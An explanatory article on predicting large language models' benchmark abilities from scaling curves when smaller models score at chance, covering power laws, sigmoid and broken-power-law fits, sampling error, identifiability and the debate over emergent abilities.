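# Predicting the capabilities of large models from scaling curves when scores are near random guessing

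## Scaling curves, random guessing and the flat region

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it. The usual method is to train several smaller models by the same recipe, plot their performance against their size or training cost, and extend the line. Researchers call the plot a scaling curve, and a formula fitted to it a scaling law. The method works well for the average error in predicting text, but much less well for scores on tests of ability. On a hard test, the small models often do no better than random guessing, so their scores show no trend to extend. The flat region is the part of the curve where the score stays at the guessing level as scale increases.

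### Pretraining loss and training compute

Pretraining, the first stage of training, starts with a huge body of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then slightly changes the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to raise the probability of the token that came next.

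Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts the next token in text it did not train on. The loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token, and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1/10 gives 2.30. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of 10.8.

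Researchers usually measure training compute by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

### Power laws

Plotted against compute, pretraining loss tends to follow

L = a·C^(−b) + c

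where C is training compute, c is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and b sets how fast the loss approaches that floor. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, subtracting c and putting both axes on a logarithmic scale turns the curve into a nearly straight line, which is what makes it easy to extend. The exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted curves without a floor, found 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so that doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%.

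Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with real constants:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text itself, the second term for the model being too small, and the third for its having trained on too little data. Putting three models into the formula, each with 20 tokens per parameter, gives:

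| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Loss above 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.58 | 0.89 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.13 | 0.44 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.91 | 0.22 |

Every hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss above the floor, which corresponds to b ≈ 0.15. A forecaster who had trained only the first two models and knew the floor could predict the third loss correctly by halving 0.44. The geometric mean probability that the models assign to the correct next token rises from 7.6% to 11.9% to 14.8%.

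Real forecasts of this kind have been accurate. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the same three-constant formula to runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code base. Marin, an open model-building project, made a public forecast with Delphi, a scaling ladder (a series of models trained by one recipe at rising compute) that runs from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one model on that ladder, a forecast registered in advance, from runs with 300 times less compute, came within 0.2% of the largest model's loss. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports tests in which the Hoffmann formula's forecasts got worse as the gap in compute widened, and Hoffmann and colleagues had themselves noticed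 some curvature in the line.

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) shows how a power law can arise, using about the simplest model that produces one. A learner memorises labelled items and errs only on items it has not seen. If all items are equally common, the error falls exponentially with the number of examples. If instead the i-th most common item appears with frequency proportional to i^−(α+1), roughly as words do, some rarer items always remain unseen, and the error after n examples is proportional to n^−β, where β = α/(1+α). With α = 0.1, β is 0.09, about as small as the exponents for language models.

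In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the exponent for data from measurements on text. More data lets a model detect weaker links between words that are further apart. The exponent depends on how fast those links weaken with distance and how much the extra context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The prediction matched small transformers trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. However, Cagnetta and colleagues note that other researchers have found power-law loss on artificial data that contain no power laws, so it is still unclear whether power laws in the data are the cause. For now, the scaling law is an observed regularity, known to hold only over the range where it has been checked.

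### Accuracy and chance level

People usually care less about pretraining loss itself than about whether a model can solve a mathematics problem or write a working program. They test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Downstream accuracy is the share of those questions the model gets right.

There are two common ways to give a model a multiple-choice question. OpenAI showed GPT-4 all four options and had it choose a letter. Scaling ladders often use the other method, which *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes. The tester computes the probability the model gives to each option and counts the question as correct if the right option has the highest probability. Other benchmarks have no options, such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model must write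 out a solution, and only the final answer counts.

Chance level is the score a model would get by guessing. It is 25% on a four-choice test and close to 0% when the model must write out the answer, because there are so many possible wrong answers. An uneven answer key raises it. If 60% of the answers on a yes/no test are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 60% without showing any ability. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) therefore defines chance level as the accuracy of the best constant answer, and rescales accuracy a to (a − b)/(1 − b), where b is the chance level. A score of 40% on a four-choice test with a chance level of 25% becomes 0.20, which is a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score.

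Delphi's loss is predictable to a fraction of a percent, but its accuracy does not always improve as its loss falls. According to marin-community, its benchmark scores stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Delphi's models stay at the floor on GSM8K until 10^22 FLOP, and that the 10^23 FLOP model scores 25.9%.

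### The three regions of a learning curve

Researchers had described the flat region before large language models existed. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each training set and cut it into portions, each roughly twice the size of the one before, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each portion they searched for the best model size, and they scored every model on the same held-out examples. The work used about 50 years of GPU time.

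In every domain, the error fell as a power law in the amount of data. The last column of the table, calculated from the exponents, gives the factor by which the data would have to grow to halve the error if the power law held that far.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | loss | 0.066 | × 36,000 |
| Predicting characters | loss | 0.094 | × 1,600 |
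| Translation | wrong tokens | 0.128 | × 220 |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | × 10 |
| Image classification | wrong labels | 0.309 | × 9 |
| Image classification | loss | 0.350 | × 7 |

Existing theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. Better architectures moved a curve down without making it steeper, but the choice of measure did change the slope. With the same networks and data, the exponent for image classification rose from 0.309 to 0.488 when an image counted as correct if the true label was among the model's top five guesses.

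From these results, Hestness and colleagues sketched a curve with three regions. In the small-data region, a model can do no better than "best" or random guessing. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) explains that "best" guessing means guessing from how often each output occurs. In the power-law region that follows, each new example helps. In the last region, that of irreducible error, the curve flattens again because the data are noisy or some labels are wrong.

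The evidence for the three regions is uneven. The power-law region appeared everywhere, but the researchers reached the irreducible region only on toy problems, never on a real task. The clear measurement of the small-data region comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With fewer than about 25 pictures per class, the networks were wrong about 99.9% of the time, the same as random guessing. Their loss was also no better than random guessing, at 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) or more. Loss and accuracy were therefore flat together, unlike on Delphi.

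### Three reasons for a flat curve

ImageNet is a case of too little data, and theory suggests why the learning curve in such cases can stay flat and then bend. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial data built from nested rules, similar to a grammar. With few examples, sampling noise hides the correlations that would reveal the rules. The learning curve is S-shaped and steepest at about v·m^L examples, where v is the number of symbols, m the number of ways to expand each one, and L the number of levels. Each extra level therefore multiplies the data needed by m.

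A model can also be too small, and then more data will not help. In the speech experiments of Hestness and colleagues, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while one with 87 million kept close to the trend for much longer. Those plateaus were well above guessing, but a small enough network would have its plateau at the guessing level. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, built this into a formula. They required the error to return to ε₀, the error of a random guesser, as either the data or the model shrinks to nothing; with ten equally common classes, ε₀ is 90%. Their formula is

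error = ε₀ · e/√(e² + η²)

where e is a sum of power laws in data and model size, much like that of Hoffmann and colleagues, and η sets where the curve leaves the guessing level. The formula fitted their measurements closely. But they say they chose this particular bridge between guessing and the power law for convenience, and the bridge is exactly the part that a forecaster in the flat region needs.

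These two causes can be separated by holding model size fixed and adding data, or by holding the data fixed and increasing model size. A scaling ladder usually increases both together, so flat scores across the ladder do not show whether the models are too small or have too little data.

The third possibility is that the test is too hard for every model on the ladder. In that case, neither extra data nor extra parameters, within the range of the ladder, will raise the score, and the choice is between a bigger ladder and an easier or more finely graded test. Van Adrichem and colleagues found combinations of model family and benchmark where every model scored zero, and left them out of their main comparison. OpenAI also excluded hard cases. Alongside loss, it forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, but it left out the 15 hardest problems and fitted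 its curves only to problems that every small model had solved at least once. The success of that forecast therefore has little to do with the flat region.

Bad configuration can also leave a model scoring no better than random guessing, and this trivial cause needs to be ruled out first. Hestness and colleagues saw such "accuracy cliffs" even when the model had plenty of data.

### The forecasting problem

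Given a set of models in the flat region, the forecaster has to say at what scale the score will start to rise, how fast it will climb, and how high it will go. Van Adrichem and colleagues use a curve, the floored sigmoid, that has a constant for each of these. Without the extra term their own method adds, it reads

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(k·x + m)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where x is the logarithm of training compute. The score sits at F until the S-shaped part overtakes it. Where that happens depends mainly on m and k; k also sets the steepness, and A is the ceiling. Models at chance level fix F and leave the rest almost free, which is why ordinary fits fail there. Even outside the flat region the fits are shaky: Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that test performance followed a clean linear trend, after a suitable transformation,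 in only 39% of the cases they examined.

Developers usually get to train the largest model only once, so they settle questions about it on small ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025), for example, fits scaling laws to models of 190 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the performance of one with 13 billion. It also describes choosing between two training sets by training a small model on each and keeping the set whose model scores better. If both small models score no better than random guessing, their scores don't help with that choice, and the developer has to pick an easier test or pay for bigger trial runs.

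Safety teams want to predict at what scale a model will acquire a dangerous ability, early enough to prepare safeguards or postpone the training run. Even if the largest model so far scores at chance, the next one may score much higher, which is why abilities can seem to appear suddenly. OpenAI argued in the GPT-4 report that developers should register predictions of a model's capabilities before training it, and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field.

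## What scores at chance level can tell a forecaster

Forecasting from scores at chance level is first a statistical problem. Even if every ability grew along a smooth curve of known shape, the scores of small models might not show whether the rise was about to begin or still far off. The following example uses invented numbers to show how large the problem is.

### Two curves that look the same at small scale

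Suppose that accuracy on a four-choice test follows

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75·σ(2(C − C₀))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the floored sigmoid and C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The score starts at the chance level of 25% and climbs towards 100%. C₀ is the midpoint, the scale at which the model is halfway between the two. The forecaster knows all this and lacks only C₀, which is either 23 or 25.

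| Compute (FLOP) | Accuracy if C₀ = 23 | Accuracy if C₀ = 25 | Questions needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 25.2% | 25.0% | about 440,000 |
| 10^21 | 26.3% | 25.0% | about 8,400 |
| 10^22 | 33.9% | 25.2% | about 200 |
| 10^23 | 62.5% | 26.3% | fewer than 20 |
| 10^24 | 91% | 34% | fewer than 20 |

The two curves almost coincide at 10^21 FLOP, but at 10^24 FLOP one predicts a nearly perfect score and the other a score barely above chance.

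The last column follows from sampling error. A test is a sample of questions, so a model's score differs somewhat from its true accuracy p. The typical size of that difference, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n questions. With p = 0.25 and 1,000 questions, it is 1.4 points, slightly more than the 1.3-point gap between the curves at 10^21 FLOP. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors. Meeting that standard here takes 2.8² × 0.1875 / 0.01324² ≈ 8,400 questions, where 0.1875 is 0.25 × 0.75 and 0.01324 is the gap.

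Adding smaller models to the scaling curve hardly helps, because each tenfold cut in compute shrinks the gap about sevenfold and so multiplies the number of questions needed to detect it by about 50. A model at 10^20 FLOP therefore provides only about 2% as much evidence as one at 10^21. With a single run at 10^22 FLOP, a few hundred questions would be enough to detect the gap.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of calculation, known as power analysis, to check whether a benchmark can test a given hypothesis. Developers often skip it. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such statistics, observes that a two-point gap between models on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. It also reports that when testers sample several answers to each question, the correct standard error can be more than three times the one they usually report.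 Asking 1,000 questions eight times each is therefore a poor substitute for asking 8,000 different questions. Models that differ only in their seed also score differently, which adds noise.

The forecaster in the example also knew the chance level exactly. Researchers at Apple had to estimate it for *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* by averaging the scores of ten tiny models that each used less than 10^17 FLOP. An error of one point in such an estimate would be nearly as large as the signal at 10^21 FLOP.

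Lucky guesses cause most of the difficulty. If the model had to write out its answers, chance level would be zero and the formula would become σ(2(C − C₀)). At 10^21 FLOP, the more promising curve would then predict 18 correct answers in 1,000 and the other fewer than one, so 1,000 questions would usually be enough to tell them apart. The problem would remain at smaller scales, though, since at 10^20 FLOP even the more promising curve predicts only two or three correct answers.

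### What flat scores leave undetermined

Real forecasters rarely know the slope and ceiling of the curve in advance. Write it as

accuracy = F + (A − F)·σ(k(C − C₀))

with floor F, ceiling A, slope k and midpoint C₀. A parameter is identifiable if enough data would reveal its value, and flat scores identify only F.

Scores at chance level rule out curves that should already have risen visibly. If a model trained with 10^21 FLOP scores exactly 25% on 1,000 questions, its true accuracy is unlikely to be above about 27.7%. For a curve with a slope of 2 and a ceiling of 100%, this excludes midpoints below 10^22.6 FLOP but none above that. This lower bound depends on the slope, which the forecaster doesn't know. With a slope of 4, it drops to 10^21.8 FLOP, and a curve with that midpoint reaches 76% at 10^22 FLOP. A chance-level score therefore gives little assurance that a model trained with ten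 times the compute will also score near chance.

When the score begins to rise, it is still far below the midpoint, and the formula is close to

accuracy ≈ F + (A − F)·e^(−k·C₀)·e^(k·C)

Accurate scores from several models on this part of the curve would reveal the slope. The ceiling and the midpoint, however, appear only in the product (A − F)·e^(−k·C₀), so a curve with a low ceiling and an early midpoint can give the same early scores as one with a high ceiling and a later midpoint. All four curves below pass through 26.3% at 10^21 FLOP.

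| Slope | Midpoint | Ceiling | Score at 10^20 | Score at 10^21 | Score at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100% | 25.5% | 26.3% | 45% |
| 2 | 23 | 100% | 25.2% | 26.3% | 91% |
| 4 | 22 | 100% | 25.0% | 26.3% | 100% |
| 2 | 22.45 | 50% | 25.2% | 26.3% | 49% |

No test of ordinary size could distinguish the curves at 10^20 FLOP. Even at 10^22 FLOP, the two curves with a slope of 2 are less than two points apart, although one ends twice as high as the other. Forecasts from real models have errors on a similar scale. A standard scaling law that van Adrichem and colleagues fitted to Delphi's models up to 10^20 FLOP predicted a GSM8K score for the largest model that was 13 points too low.

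In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) describe S-curves for oil production and COVID-19 cases that fitted past data closely but failed as forecasts. They explain that early data carry a lot of information about the initial growth rate but very little about the final level or the inflection point, where growth starts to slow. In a simulated epidemic, forecasts made before the real inflection point placed it close to the date of the forecast. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) reports the same pattern in a logistic growth model, where 22 observations from the first five days identified the growth rate but not the upper limit. A forecaster whose models all score at chance has even less information, because the scores don't show the growth rate either.

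In principle, three exact points determine a logistic curve, including its ceiling, but nothing guarantees that the real curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues constructed a family of S-curves with different ceilings that agree exactly until the one with the lowest ceiling reaches half its height. Even unlimited, error-free data from below that point would not be enough to distinguish the curves. The researchers argue that if the data do not contain the information needed to determine the ceiling, fitting a formula that has a definite ceiling yields only "spurious certainty".

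### Formulas that include the flat region

An ordinary power law is steepest at the start, so it cannot describe a scaling curve that begins flat. The formula from Rosenfeld and colleagues, error = ε₀·e/√(e² + η²), avoids this. Written out, its sum of power laws is

e = n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c∞

Here n is the amount of training data and m the number of parameters. The exponents α and β set how fast more data and a bigger model help, b converts between the two, and c∞ is the part that remains however large both become. While e is much larger than η, the error stays at the guessing level ε₀. Once e is much smaller than η, the error is close to ε₀·e/η and follows a power law.

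If data are the bottleneck, this formula makes accuracy rise above chance in proportion to n^(2α) at first, and makes the error fall as n^(−α) later. Because both depend on α, a precise measurement of the early rise would also give the exponent of the later decline. But that link comes only from the formula's square root, a convenient way to connect guessing to the power law, so the forecast would depend on the choice of formula as much as on the data.

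Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, loosened the link with one more parameter:

(ε − ε∞)/(ε₀ − ε)^α = β·x^c

Here ε is the error, x is the amount of training data, ε₀ is again the guessing level, and ε∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The exponent c is negative and sets how fast the error eventually falls, while β sets the horizontal position of the curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) explains that the new parameter α, which is unrelated to Rosenfeld's α, controls how strongly the curve holds to the guessing level at the start. The formula is an ordinary power law with a floor when α = 0 and a sigmoid in the logarithm of x when α = 1. The curves in the first example have α = 1 and c = −0.87.

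Under the formula, accuracy near the guessing level rises in proportion to x^(|c|/α). A forecaster could therefore estimate the ratio of c to α from early scores, but not either value separately, and the later part of the curve depends on c. The formula's flexibility reflects more accurately what early scores can show, but it makes a forecast from them even less certain.

The most general formula comes from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. On logarithmic axes it is a chain of nearly straight segments with smooth bends, which they call breaks, between them:

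y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

The measure of performance is y, and x can be data, parameters or compute. The limit at unlimited scale is a, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the slope of the opening segment. Each bend has a location dᵢ, a change of slope cᵢ and a sharpness fᵢ, with smaller values of fᵢ making it sharper. A flat region at the start means c₀ = 0 and b = ε₀ − a. With a single bend, that leaves

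error = a + (ε₀ − a)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

A sharp bend is almost undetectable from scores at smaller scales. On a four-choice test with a = 0, c = 1 and f = 0.1, accuracy is 25.007% at half the scale of the bend and 92.5% at ten times the scale of the bend. By the convention used earlier, it would take about 270 million questions to distinguish 25.007% from guessing.

### Why a good fit is not a forecast

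All these formulas fit real measurements well, and their inventors also tested them on larger scales than those used to fit them. Rosenfeld and colleagues used six image datasets and three text datasets, and repeatedly halved the data and quartered the size of the models. On ImageNet, they fitted the formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the images. It then predicted the error of the larger models with an average deviation of 4.5%. In a similar test on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the average deviation was 0.5%.

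However, the predictions were poor when the fitted points lay in or near the flat region, as with photographs of aircraft, textures and human actions. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that meaningful information about the rate of improvement appears only once the error leaves its initial plateau. At the other end of the curve, the fits put c∞ at practically zero for four of the six image datasets, which would mean perfect accuracy with enough data and parameters. More likely, the measurements did not reach far enough to show the limit.

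Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their formula on 72 image-classification tasks, 5 in translation, 5 in language modelling and 10 from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They fitted each curve up to half the largest value of x and predicted the rest, so no forecast went beyond twice the largest value used for fitting. On the image tasks, their formula beat three simpler ones more than 70% of the time. For BIG-Bench, they picked the five tasks on which training helped most and scored each in two ways. That selection is sensible for comparing formulas, but a forecaster can learn little from it about tasks on which models stay at chance.

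Caballero and colleagues then tested their formula on the same collection, and it gave the best forecast on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. The formula from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, which had been best on most of the image tasks, was now best on 14% of them. Such a comparison shows only that a formula did better than the others tested. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough bends, so a close fit by itself is not evidence that the formula is right.

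Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give an example of a curve that fits well but forecasts badly. They trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and fitted a power law with a floor to its error. Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 gave nearly identical curves over the measured range. The best fit was −0.24, but −0.40 better predicted the error at one to two billion examples. The exponent was this uncertain even though performance was well above the guessing level and the data looked like a straight line on logarithmic axes. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), such small ambiguities matter because the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance to the forecast, and because uncertainty about the floor is tied to uncertainty about the slope.

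In the most direct test of forecasting past a bend in a scaling curve, Caballero and colleagues trained a very small, single-block transformer to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples. They averaged over more than 1,000 runs at each size, far more than would be practical with a large model. The curve bends sharply at about 415 examples. They needed training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the bend, to predict the rest of the curve accurately.

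To test whether still more runs would have helped, they simulated the fitted curve without noise, as if they had averaged over infinitely many runs, and tried again. They still needed points up to about 415 examples, practically at the bend, so averaging out the noise could lower the necessary scale from 720 to about 415 but no further.

Caballero and colleagues report one set of test scores that they could forecast at more than 100,000 times the scale of the points they fitted, so distance alone doesn't make a forecast impossible. But if the curve bends sharply beyond the largest model fitted, the smaller models' scores contain no sign of the bend, and Caballero and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past it. Their conclusion applies to forecasts that use only the score itself. Some other measurement on the same models might still show the bend coming.

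### How often test scores follow a trend

Measuring how common such surprises are requires more than a few well-behaved tasks. Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained language models of different sizes on several collections of text and scored them on 46 tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared each score with the models' loss on held-out text and sorted the tasks by the shape of the curve. On 18 tasks (39%), the scores followed a clean linear trend, lying close to a straight line when plotted against, for example, the exponential of the loss. On the other 28, the score got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose in an S-shape, a pattern they call breakthrough scaling.

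The 39% is the share of tasks with straight-line trends in one set of experiments, though it is sometimes quoted as the share of abilities that can be predicted. A breakthrough task might be predictable with an S-shaped formula, given data points on both sides of the rise. A task without a trend might have shown one if the models had covered a wider range, and a task on which every model scored at chance would also appear to have no trend.

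Their findings about experimental set-up are more worrying for a forecaster. Comparing models trained on different texts requires measuring their loss on a common text, and the choice of that text can change the result. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, models trained on the web collections C4 and RedPajama followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, C4 looked like a much better training set. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which training set looked better. One way to avoid this problem is to keep the training data fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss and ability correspond across changes in scale and architecture, as long as all the models train on the same data.

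Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that Gadre's group and another group, led by Magnusson, had both used. The two groups had trained on some of the same text collections, but their models, prompts and sometimes the number of answer options differed. On CommonsenseQA, the score rose and fell as scale increased in Gadre's results but improved smoothly in Magnusson's. Gadre's version had fewer answer options, so its chance level was higher. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Magnusson's models showed no trend because they covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend was easier to see in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range. A region can therefore look flat partly because of which models the researchers trained.

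Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and say that better techniques may overcome these difficulties. Five months later, the Apple researchers replied that much of the irregularity disappears in a controlled experiment. They trained their own models, up to 17 billion parameters, in 130 experiments, and scored them on twelve popular benchmarks. When the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed, they found, a simple formula describes the results:

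−ln Q = A/C^α

where C is now compute itself and not its logarithm, and Q is accuracy, which on multiple-choice tests they rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. A and α are constants for each benchmark. They fitted these to models of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, against 2.5 for Caballero's formula with one bend. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K.

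The formula has only two constants partly because it assumes that every model would eventually reach a perfect score. That assumption removes the ambiguity between ceiling and midpoint. The accurate predictions suggest that it does little harm over a factor of 6.7, but they don't show that it would hold over a factor of 1,000.

The Apple researchers fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy and disturbed the fit. They also say that extrapolation is reliable only above some amount of compute, which differs from task to task, and that fits below it can be brittle. That amount also depends on the training data. They trained their main models on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and when they trained models on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics fell to chance. They therefore offer no way to forecast from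 scores at chance, although they disagree with Lourie and colleagues about how regular scores are above it.

Another response is to give up fixed formulas. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of curves fits the variety of real tasks, and trains a neural network to predict a model's future scores from its past ones. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99%, against 3.56% for logistic curves. The network also receives the model's loss on individual tokens. Near chance, past scores offer little to extrapolate from, so any useful signal would have to come from these losses.

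In the example at the start of this section, the Apple researchers' five-point rule would exclude models that used less than about 5 × 10^21 FLOP if the midpoint is at 10^23 FLOP, or less than about 5 × 10^23 FLOP if the midpoint is at 10^25. A forecaster whose largest model used 10^21 FLOP would have nothing to fit in either case.

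## Emergent abilities: the claim and the definition

When every model in a series of increasing size scores at chance on a test, the next larger model may also score at chance, or it may pass. In 2022, two groups of researchers collected cases in which a larger model had passed. The models they covered date from 2020 to 2022 and were soon overtaken. One of the largest scored 60% on MMLU, a four-choice test covering 57 subjects, while OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 86%. Researchers still use the definition of emergent abilities that came out of the 2022 work.

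### Three claims in one definition

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't. They add that nobody could have predicted it by extending a scaling law from the smaller models. On a scaling curve, the score stays near random up to some threshold and then rises well above random. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

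The evidence that small models lack an ability is that they score near chance, but a model with a little of the ability could also score near chance. Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-bench tasks they counted as emergent, the models' loss on the right answers was already falling with scale while their scores were still close to random.

The definition requires a score "substantially above random" for an ability to count as present at large scale, but it gives no numerical threshold. Two members of the team sorted the BIG-bench tasks by judgement and labelled a task emergent only if both were confident.

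For a forecaster, the most important claim is that extrapolation fails. Wei and colleagues infer this from the flat curve, because extending a flat line gives another flat line. They also did not find another measurement that would have predicted the rise. They say one cannot tell from the falling loss at what scale the score will start to climb.

### The cases

All the cases below use few-shot prompting, in which the model sees one or more worked examples before the question. OpenAI developed GPT-3, DeepMind developed Gopher and Google developed PaLM. The addition scores and Gopher's 60% come from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), and the rest come from Wei and colleagues.

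| Test | Models | Before the jump | After the jump | Gap in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | GPT-3 | 8% at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 80% at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | × 14 |
| MMLU | Gopher | about 25% at 1.3 × 10^22 | 60% at 5.5 × 10^23 | × 43 |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | near chance at 1.3 × 10^22 | over 20 points above chance at 5.5 × 10^23 | × 43 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | near chance at 2.9 × 10^23 | above chance at 2.5 × 10^24 | × 9 |

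TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its developers chose the questions so that GPT-3 would answer them incorrectly, and GPT-3 did not score above chance at any size.

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It is the closest example here to a real forecast that failed. GPT-3's curve stayed flat at chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. They proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

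None of the families had a model inside the gap shown in the last column, so each threshold is known only to within that factor, and these cases reveal little about the shape of the rise. Smooth curves fit the scores well. For addition, Ganguli and colleagues report less than 1% for every GPT-3 model below 6 billion parameters. The S-curve from the previous section, with a floor of 0, a ceiling of 100% and a slope of 3.4, gives about 0.8% for the 2.7-billion-parameter model and passes through both scores in the table. For Gopher on MMLU, a slope of 2 is enough, since a curve that reaches 60% at the largest model would be at about 27% at the next largest. "Abrupt" here therefore means a steep rise between widely spaced models, and the data do not show a break in the curve.

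The two papers even give different model sizes for the point where accuracy on addition starts to rise. Wei and colleagues list addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters, although the model of that size got only 8% of sums right. Ganguli and colleagues place the transition somewhere between 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, depending on the operation and the number of digits.

### Smooth loss beside abrupt skills

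Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, point out that pretraining loss falls so regularly that companies can plan investments around it, yet the same models gain particular skills at scales that nobody predicted. Both can be true because any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. If the answers to three-digit sums make up one token in a million, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to nearly zero, the average loss falls by about 0.000005, too little to see on a scaling curve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

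Their third example, besides addition and MMLU, is writing programs. Google's models improved very little at this over a hundredfold increase in size. When they then roughly doubled in size, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%. Most of the programs still failed, so this is a much weaker case than addition. Ganguli and colleagues were concerned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way, without any sign in the smaller models.

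### How common breakthroughs were

BIG-bench has more than 200 tasks, which made it possible to count how often such jumps happen rather than rely on three examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that the benchmark's developers measured linearity, which is steady improvement with scale, and breakthroughness, which is a sudden jump at some scale.

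Berti and colleagues also describe a score of this type that other researchers used later. It divides the difference between the best and worst results by the median step from one model to the next. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 85/10 = 8.5, while four evenly spaced results over the same range would get 3. Its weakness is that it depends on which models are included. Adding two smaller models at 3% and 4% raises the score from 8.5 to about 17, so a long flat region can increase it even when the final jump is the same.

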